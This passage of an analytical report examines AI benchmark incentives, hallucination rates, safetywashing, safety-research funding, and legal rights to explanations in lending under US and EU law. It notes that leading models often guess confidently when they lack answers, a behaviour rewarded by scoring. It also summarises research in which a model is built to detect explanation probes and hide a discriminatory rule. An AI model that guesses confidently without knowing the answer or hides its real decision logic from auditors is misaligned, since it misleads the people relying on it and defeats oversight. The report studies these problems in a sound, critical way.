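Training can also reward confidence directly. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove that incentive.

### How often leading models guess

The argument about scoring is mathematically simple, but it assumes that developers try to maximise their benchmark scores. According to recent figures, developers facing the same benchmarks have made very different choices.

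Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a set of 3,000 factual questions called AA-Omniscience to calculate a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, had explained the incentive more than a year earlier, but the company's models still guess often.

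The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. The table compares three models under that rule, under accuracy-only scoring, and under a penalty of 9 points. The last column is only an illustration, because the models might have declined more questions if they had known about the penalty.

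| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 17.3% | 65 | 48 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 58 | 54 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

A different model ranks first under each scoring rule. Someone writing jokes or searching for research ideas might reasonably choose Claude Opus 5.5, since they can discard bad answers. A bank that can't check every answer might prefer Argon, even though it has less knowledge.

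Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists use to rank models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding false answers makes up 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall despite a hallucination rate of 59%. Reducing that rate to 11% without losing any right answers would raise its overall score by 2.4 points, a useful gain when some of the leading models are only a point apart. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a model that stops guessing also loses some lucky right answers. Most of the other tests in the index mark tasks as passed or failed, with no credit for stopping when unsure.

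Still, a small weight can be enough to reward caution. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's improvement partly to fewer false answers and ranked it level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. But the reward can disappear when the tests change. After the firm replaced or updated several benchmarks in October, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

That update addressed another bad incentive. If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, a model may have seen them in training, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or hidden answers. Private questions test robustness better because a model has to handle cases it hasn't seen, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

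Few benchmarks in the main index test robustness directly. A separate index from Artificial Analysis, for models that make decisions, tests whether a model's decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. If a lender used a model that failed this test, an applicant's result could depend on whether "approve" or "refuse" came first in a list. The index also has a multiple-choice test that lets models decline to answer.

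### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers can sometimes improve their scores on a safety benchmark without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. To see how easily this could happen, Ren and colleagues checked whether more capable models automatically did better on safety benchmarks.

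The researchers first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so they used it as a measure of general capability. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed.

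| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
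| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour and power-seeking in games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat a user's preferred answer | −67% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A developer could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and describe it as a safety improvement. But more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, so a developer would have to work on that problem specifically.

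The choice of metric can determine whether a benchmark mostly measures a model's calibration or its accuracy. Calibration error and the Brier score are two common measures of whether a model's confidence is reliable. Calibration error only compares confidence with accuracy, so a model that is 70% confident should be right 70% of the time. The Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, so comparing models by Brier score mostly meant comparing their accuracy. Ren and colleagues say the score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on the same model.

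Benchmarks can be misused despite good intentions and clear warnings. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions where the context leaves the answer unclear and, for comparison, questions where the context makes it clear. Scores on the clear questions had a 77% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that prominent developers such as Google DeepMind had reported those scores as evidence of safety.

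A property can be valuable even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. A bank benefits when a model stops repeating misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters more to someone deciding how to spend additional safety funding, because a grant to raise a score achieves little if the score will rise anyway as models improve. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

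The study is also dated, because its models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far weaker than those of 2026. A property that correlated with capability then may not do so now. Artificial Analysis's figures support the main idea that some properties don't improve automatically with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable overall than Gemini 4 Argon but guesses far more often when it lacks the answer.

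Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how closely any new safety benchmark tracks capability. Kalai and colleagues warn that developers may neglect even a good safety test that is separate from the main benchmarks, because those carry more weight. A score changes developers' incentives most when they can't raise it just by making models more capable and it counts towards a ranking they care about.

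### What governments, donors and investors have paid for

Governments have funded work on explainability and robustness that companies had little reason to pay for and give away. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built systems that could explain their decisions and tested them on about 12,700 people. The programme also left a public collection of software and research. Its managers concluded that people preferred systems with explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and an explanation that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. As in the consumer experiments in an earlier section, people could like an explanation without making better decisions with it.

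A second DARPA programme, GARD, began in 2020 and paid for defences against inputs designed to cause errors in a model. It produced Armory, a platform for testing such defences, and supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that IBM created. A bank can use this software without having paid for the research, so a private company would have hesitated to fund it.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) mainly funds university research. In 2023 it gave $10.9 million to the first 11 projects in a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, shared the cost. NSF money can also reach company-led research. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, and the only university researcher among them, Santosh Vempala, received partial support from the NSF and the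 Simons Foundation, a charity.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does its own research and funds other people's. It develops Inspect, free software that anyone can use to test a model. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control and behaving as intended. By February 2026, with more money from governments, companies and charities, the fund had reached £27 million and supported about 60 projects. Most of that work is too recent to judge by its results.

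Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated. Among the conference papers on safety, 120 acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, the next two charitable funders. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had invited proposals earlier that year for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. It has also funded a source of evidence about the field. According to Semafor, it gave more than $100 million to the Georgetown centre whose researchers produced the 2% figure. When one donor supports so much of a field, its views about which risks matter can shape what researchers study.

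But donors can't account for most of the growth in safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available (16%) had one. These figures are probably a little low because the search missed some links. Even so, most of the new papers seem to come from researchers outside the specialist organisations, who may be motivated by interest from conferences, employers and students as well as their own concern about the subject.

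A grant also has less effect if it pays for work that would have happened anyway. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, subsidising one company's safety work led another company to do less. Providers might likewise do less to find weaknesses in their own systems if a government pays universities to look for them. Public money does the most good when it funds work that no company expects to profit from, such as a shared test platform.

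Private investors are also funding interpretability. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining and changing the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and found internal features that matched known biological structures.

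These investments show that some people expect interpretability to make money. Their intended customers want to correct a model's faults or learn something new from it, such as which patterns in DNA matter. Better interpretability tools could eventually make it cheaper for a bank to give refused loan applicants a faithful reason, but the bank would still need an incentive to do so.

### What company laboratories publish

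Large AI companies publish fewer papers than leading universities, but their papers receive more citations on average. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. After dividing credit for each paper among the institutions involved, they counted 1,527 company papers, with an average of 78 citations each, and 3,578 university papers, with an average of 22. A young researcher who wants to be cited therefore has a reason to work on the subjects that companies favour.

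Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues used a broad definition that covered a system's whole life, including after release, so these figures aren't comparable with the conference count either. They found that the companies' most influential safety work was about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Universities had more influence on ethics and bias.

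They are mainly concerned that little research covers problems that arise after release. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight higher-risk areas, including medicine, finance and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

| Area | Company papers | Share of company papers | University papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
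| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| False answers and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

The last row is an exception to the general pattern, since the share of papers on false answers and coding errors, which paying customers notice, was about twice as large at companies as at universities. Companies devoted a smaller share than universities to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, but these differences are what the economics of externalities would predict.

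Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives. A company has detailed records of how people use its systems and where the systems fail. Publishing research based on those records could put off customers, attract regulators or help someone sue. Outside researchers don't have this worry, but they can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues also think that concern about existential risk has drawn attention towards the models themselves and away from the products companies build with them.

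The commercial explanation is incomplete, because universities also gave these areas little attention. Lack of data is probably part of the reason, and conferences may also prefer a new training method to a careful study of one bank's lending system. The keyword search can also misclassify papers. It wouldn't count a paper about loan refusals as finance if the title and abstract never mention "finance" or "financial", and it might count a paper that mentions hospitals but has little to do with how they use AI.

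To make up for the missing data, Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave, with privacy protection and some legal protection for companies that take part. Researchers could then see which unusual inputs cause failures, check explanations against real decisions, and trace a harmful output back to the organisation responsible. The legal protection would have to be narrow, because stopping injured people from using the evidence would remove one of the main reasons for companies to prevent harm.

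### Why papers and headcounts don't measure spending

Safety-focused companies don't always publish the largest or fastest-growing share of safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 publications from Google DeepMind by title. Safety's estimated share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The analysis suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company published more about its products while doing as much safety research as before.

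Safety's share of a laboratory's publications can also rise without any more safety work. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers in a year, 15 of them on safety. The next year it does the same research but keeps 40 of its capability papers secret from competitors. Safety's share rises from 15% to 25%. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep decline at Google DeepMind. They cited reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

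A publication count also gives the same weight to a safety paper that took a student three months as to one that needed a large team and millions of pounds' worth of computing. Some of the most valuable safety work, such as monitoring a deployed model or fixing a weakness before release, may never appear in a paper. Semafor notes that technology companies would say safety is part of the ordinary work of building their products.

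Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson calls the estimate rough. Any such estimate depends on job titles, so it may leave out an engineer who spends half the week making a model resist hidden instructions and include someone on a safety team who spends much of their time making the product more useful.

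Headcounts also leave out computing power, which can cost more than salaries. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each costing £500,000 a year, and 100 of them work on safety. It also spends £4.5 billion on computing and gives the safety team 1% of that. The safety team then has 10% of the staff but £95 million of a £5 billion budget, or 1.9%. If the team got 20% of the computing instead, its share of the budget would be 19% with the same number of people.

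Gan's model of an AI race, described earlier, started from the assumption that developers use 5% of their computing power for safety. Testing that assumption would require company records of the computing and staff time used on each project, and an agreed rule for how to count work that makes a model both safer and more capable.

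## Do legal rights to an explanation lead to better explanations?

Someone who is refused a loan has little commercial power to make the lender explain its decision. Legislators in the US and the EU have therefore created legal rights to an explanation. Lenders must give some explanation, and EU law now requires it to reflect how the system worked. But a lender can often comply without telling the applicant anything useful, and there is little evidence that the duty has changed the models lenders use.

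### What lenders owe a refused applicant

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law from the 1970s, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough for a lender to write that the applicant's score was too low. CFPB (2022), a statement from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, confirmed that this requirement applies even when lenders use complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's analysis, added that it also applies to lenders using another company's model, and advised them to make sure their vendors could explain what drives the decisions.

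The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the bureau as saying the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, but lenders may now expect less enforcement.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid this duty by having an employee sign off each decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when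 deciding whether to offer a contract.

A newer Consumer Credit Directive covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Article 18(8), which Lawplayer reproduces, lets consumers ask the lender for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

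The EU AI Act's Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly harms their interests. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for loans that the credit directive covers.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is still uncertain. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of high-risk uses that includes assessing loan applications. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities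 have a separate deadline. A bank could therefore avoid the Act's duties by installing a model in November 2027 and not updating it, even if an update would make it more robust.

### A dispute over €10 a month

The leading EU ruling on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

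An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had already met its duty, although the company had provided nothing further. She went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answer. Few people would spend that long in court over a phone contract, so a company can expect most poor explanations to go unchallenged.

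The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough for credit scoring, if it told the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

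Companies can't refuse outright by calling their methods trade secrets. They have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

The ruling gives applicants less help in checking whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving the woman the formula, the values the company had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. She could then have tested the formula against other cases. The Court of Justice did not require such a list in every explanation, and any data about other people would have to go to a regulator or court first. Applicants will therefore often need official help to find out whether they received the truthful explanation the law requires.

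### From a refused loan to a reason code

Suppose the fruit picker from the first section applies to a lender that uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 200. The lender gives her 180 points and refuses the loan. These invented figures compare her with two other groups:

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 52 |
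| Regularity of income | 20 | 38 | 50 |
| Credit card balances | 35 | 40 | 60 |
| Time at current address | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | **180** | **203** | **247** |

The lender turns her largest shortfalls into reason codes, which are standard numbered phrases such as "balances too high compared to credit limits". US lenders usually give no more than four reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way to choose the reasons, including comparing the applicant with either group in the table.

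If this lender gives two reasons, the reasons she receives depend on which group it compares her with. Compared with applicants who barely passed, she falls furthest behind on credit history (20 points) and income (18). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on income (30) and card balances (25).

A counterfactual explanation might be that paying off her credit card would earn her 25 more points, enough to pass. The first list of reasons leaves out the card and includes only her credit history and seasonal income, neither of which she can change quickly. All of these explanations are accurate, but some are more useful to her than others.

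A complex model doesn't assign a set number of points to each factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to estimate how much each one mattered. Two popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP starts from a typical applicant and measures how the score changes as it substitutes the real applicant's details. Because the order of the substitutions can affect these changes, SHAP averages over the possible orders.

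For example, suppose a typical applicant scores 250. Irregular income alone would lower this by 10 points and a short credit history alone by 20, but together they lower it by 70. Irregular income therefore lowers the score by 10 points if SHAP substitutes it first and by 50 if it comes second, which averages 30. A short history lowers it by 20 or 60, which averages 40. SHAP would rank credit history as the main reason, although fixing either problem would be enough to pass.

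### Building explanations in or adding them later

A lender can use a model simple enough to explain directly, or keep a complex one and explain its decisions with a post-hoc method. The simple model may take more work to build, because staff have to choose and prepare its inputs carefully, and it may predict repayment less well. Post-hoc software is cheap, and LIME and SHAP are free, but the lender risks giving reasons that don't match how the model produced the decision.

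Let *K* be the extra cost of building the simple model, *A* the profit lost if it is less accurate, and *S* the cost of running and checking post-hoc explanations. Let *F* be the cost to the lender if someone proves that its explanations are misleading, and *d* the chance of that happening. If the simple model's explanations carry no such risk, the lender saves money by choosing it when

*K* + *A* < *S* + *dF*

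Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year, and a complex model would reduce the default rate from 4% to 3.9%. That would prevent 100 defaults a year, and if each costs £6,000, *A* is £600,000. If *K* is £300,000, *S* is £100,000 and *F* is £10 million, the lender will prefer the simple model only if the chance of detection is above 8%. If the two models are equally accurate, the threshold falls to 2%.

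A right to an explanation therefore affects the choice of model mainly through *d* and *F*. If nobody checks whether explanations are faithful, the cheapest way to comply is usually to keep the existing model and buy software that generates explanations for its decisions.

### Complying without informing anyone

A lender can give a misleading explanation without lying. Post-hoc explanation methods often produce different rankings of the factors behind a decision, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Suppose three of five reputable methods rank an applicant's postcode as the main reason for a refusal, which might point to indirect racial discrimination, and the other two rank income first. The lender can use one of those two and defend it as standard practice.

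*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a conflict of interest between those who give explanations and those who receive them. Engineers explaining a model to themselves want to find its faults, but a lender explaining a refusal may want to avoid a complaint. The lender also controls the model, the explanation method and its settings. A complex model usually has no single correct explanation that an outsider could compare with the lender's.

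A lender can also rig the explanation, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows. Both explanation methods test a model on artificial applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest lender can train a second model to recognise these artificial cases, then apply a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to artificial ones. Because LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule, they give harmless reasons for discriminatory decisions.

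More realistic artificial applicants would make this particular trick harder. The experiment shows that lenders could do this, but not that any have. Lenders' freedom to choose between methods is probably a bigger problem, because using it requires no fraud and leaves little evidence.

Some misleading explanations are accidental, like the errors that built up along the supply chains Hopkins and colleagues simulated. Staff may also prefer not to look closely, as in Chan's loan experiment.

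The European ruling makes deliberate rigging plainly unlawful, since a rigged explanation doesn't describe what the system "actually applied". But it may not prevent a lender from choosing the most convenient of several defensible explanations. A regulator could narrow that choice by prescribing an explanation method in advance, or by testing the model itself on applicants who differ only in their postcode.

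### Could full explanations leave everyone worse off?

Even honest explanations might have economic costs. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms, such as lenders, whose products use AI. The firms first decide whether to offer explanations, then choose their quality and finally their prices. A regulator can set an explanation level *ξ* from 0 (none) to 1 (full) and make it optional or mandatory.

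A customer's benefit from firm *i* is

*V* + *θq*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*ᵢ|

Here *V* is the basic value of the product, *q*ᵢ its quality and *p*ᵢ its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality (*θ*) and in which kind of explanation suits them (*x*). The firm's explanation method is *e*ᵢ, and *t* measures how much customers dislike a poor match between *e*ᵢ and *x*. Quality costs the firm *βq*ᵢ², while explanations cost nothing.

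Suppose one firm explains decisions by listing how much each factor contributed, and its competitor uses counterfactuals. Customers who strongly prefer one type of explanation will pay more for it. As both firms' explanations become more complete, the difference between them matters less, so the firms must compete harder on price.

The table works this out for two firms with different methods, under a mandatory explanation level, with *V* = 200, *t* = 100 and *β* = 1/144:

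| Explanation level | Price | Each firm's profit | Average customer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 49 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 24 | 143.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 193.5 |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 203.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −1, so both leave | 0 |

Customers gain from every increase up to 98%, mostly because prices fall. At 100%, the firms can compete only on price and can't recover what they spent on quality. Both leave the market, so customers lose the product.

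The paper's title therefore emphasises an extreme case. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandatory explanations generally make society better off than optional ones, or no worse off. They object to requiring full explanations in every market. They also find that regulation may be unnecessary. With these numbers, two unregulated firms would both choose an explanation level of 96%, because each would try to attract customers by explaining more than the other.

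The harm at 100% also depends on both firms leaving at once. If one left first, the other could raise its price and stay. When both firms use the same explanation method, the model has no equilibrium, meaning no stable set of choices for the firms, above a level of 64% in this example. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as another way full explanations can do harm, but it could equally mean that the model can't predict what would happen.

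Explanations cost nothing in the model, on the grounds that good software is free. A lender still has to check that the reasons are accurate, train staff, answer questions and perhaps defend against discrimination claims. If this work cost each firm in the example 3 units, the highest level at which both could break even would fall from 98% to 92%. Costs also weaken the case for leaving firms alone. In markets where customers choose mainly on quality, explanations don't affect profits in the model, so firms would have no extra revenue to pay for them.

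The model also leaves out manipulation. Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no evidence that explanations had helped anyone copy or attack a company's model, and they left the question of applicants gaming the system to future research. Gaming could make a lender's model less robust. If applicants learn that the lender's model uses their bank balance on the first of the month, some will borrow from a friend for a day, and the balance will stop predicting repayment.

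A more serious omission is that the model leaves out manipulation by the lender. In the model, a higher *ξ* always gives customers more real information. If lenders can satisfy the regulator with plausible but unfaithful reasons, *ξ* rises nominally but customers learn nothing more.

Another reason the model fits loans badly is that every customer buys from one of the two firms and nobody is refused. It shows how explanations affect competition for people who get the product, but rights to an explanation mainly protect people who are refused it.

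### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Mohammadi and colleagues assume there is no trade-off between explainability and accuracy, although companies often object that a model simple enough to explain will make worse predictions. They cite a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off a "myth". Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as neural networks and other complex models when the data are structured, well prepared and have meaningful features.

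Traditional credit data fit this description, since income, debts and missed payments are meaningful numbers in a table. The claim is less convincing for a general-purpose model that reads bank statements and free-text applications, as in this report's main example. A lender might still use the complex model to extract facts from the documents and a simple scorecard to make the decision. The scorecard would be easy to explain, but the lender would have to check the extracted facts for errors.

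A large lender may not be satisfied with a model that performs only "about as well" as another. In the example above, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the default rate was worth £600,000 a year. A difference that small would go unnoticed in many academic comparisons, but it could easily determine which model the lender buys.

A model can also look more accurate than it is. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a neural network from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. It treated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, where most survived. The pattern in the data was real, but following it would have denied new asthma patients the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive. Researchers could find this mistake only by examining how the model worked. Explainability helped with robustness here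 because the people reading the explanation wanted to find faults and could correct them.

Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, makes a different objection, arguing that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions, so observing a system's results over time may be a better test. That would help a regulator with thousands of decisions to compare, but a refused applicant has only one and needs to know whether it was based on a mistake about her.

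### Have lenders changed their models?

Mohammadi and colleagues report that US rules on reason codes pushed credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce more explainable codes. This suggests that a legal duty on lenders can create demand for better tools from their suppliers. The evidence doesn't show that the codes became more faithful, or that lenders gave up models they would otherwise have used.

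The popularity of simple scorecards in lending is weak evidence too, because lenders also like them for being cheap to run, familiar to staff and easy for bank supervisors to check.

Recent changes in the law allow a better test. In the US, researchers could check whether lenders changed their models or reason codes after the bureau withdrew its guidance in 2025. In the EU, they could compare loans covered by the Consumer Credit Directive with similar loans outside it, before and after November 2026. They could test whether lenders' stated reasons match their models' behaviour, and whether refused applicants who make the suggested changes get a loan when they next apply.

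## Do AI safety laws change what developers build?

AI safety laws require companies to test a system, keep records or publish a safety plan before anyone complains, whereas a right to an explanation only matters if a refused applicant uses it. The laws also let a public authority fine companies that don't comply. They have led some companies to disclose more and a few employers to stop using automated hiring tools. There is hardly any evidence that they have made AI systems more robust, partly because the EU's strictest duties don't apply until December 2027.

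### When a fine is worth risking

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

*C* < *pF*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *F* is the fine for breaking the rule, and *p* is the chance that a regulator discovers the breach and imposes the fine.

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion sells a loan-scoring system in the EU, and testing it as the law requires would cost €2 million a year. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for neglecting this kind of duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the company risks €30 million. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, the expected fine is €600,000 a year, and the company saves an average of €1.4 million a year by breaking the law.

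A bigger fine might not make the company comply. Raising the maximum to 7% of turnover would increase the expected fine to €1.4 million, which is still less than the cost of testing. If the chance of discovery rose to 10% instead, the expected fine would be €3 million, and the company would comply.

A regulator may fine a first offender far less than the maximum, but it may also order the system off the market. Many managers obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would cost less.

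The chance that a regulator discovers a violation also varies by duty. A regulator can see in minutes that a company has not published a required document, but needs staff, time and access to find out whether a lending model would fail in a recession. If the chance of discovery is 50% for the missing document and 2% for the fragile model, the same fine gives the company 25 times as much incentive to publish the document as to fix the model.

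### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, lending and education, and AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. The main duties of a high-risk system's provider are:

| Duty | What the provider must do | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system, throughout its life | Robustness |
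| Records | Write technical documentation before sale, and make the system log events automatically | Accountability |
| Transparency | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, where it may fail and how to interpret its output | Explainability |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it | Accountability and robustness |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each, cope with errors and resist attacks | Robustness |

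"Appropriate" is vague, so European standards bodies are writing technical standards to define it. Under the Act, a provider that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including loan assessment, the provider checks its own compliance. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The chance that a fragile lending model is discovered therefore depends almost entirely on what regulators do after it goes on sale.

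Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must give documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation could help a bank understand a model it has licensed, but the bank couldn't use it to explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, but Meta declined to sign it.

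A new ban may affect design more directly than any of these duties. Since 2 December 2026, a European Union amendment to the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems built for this purpose and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must withstand users' foreseeable attempts to get around them, so this is a robustness rule judged by results. A regulator can test a public image generator as easily as any user can, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, so both *p* and *F* are high. But the ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

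### What delay does to early investment

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models; duties to tell people about chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
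| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
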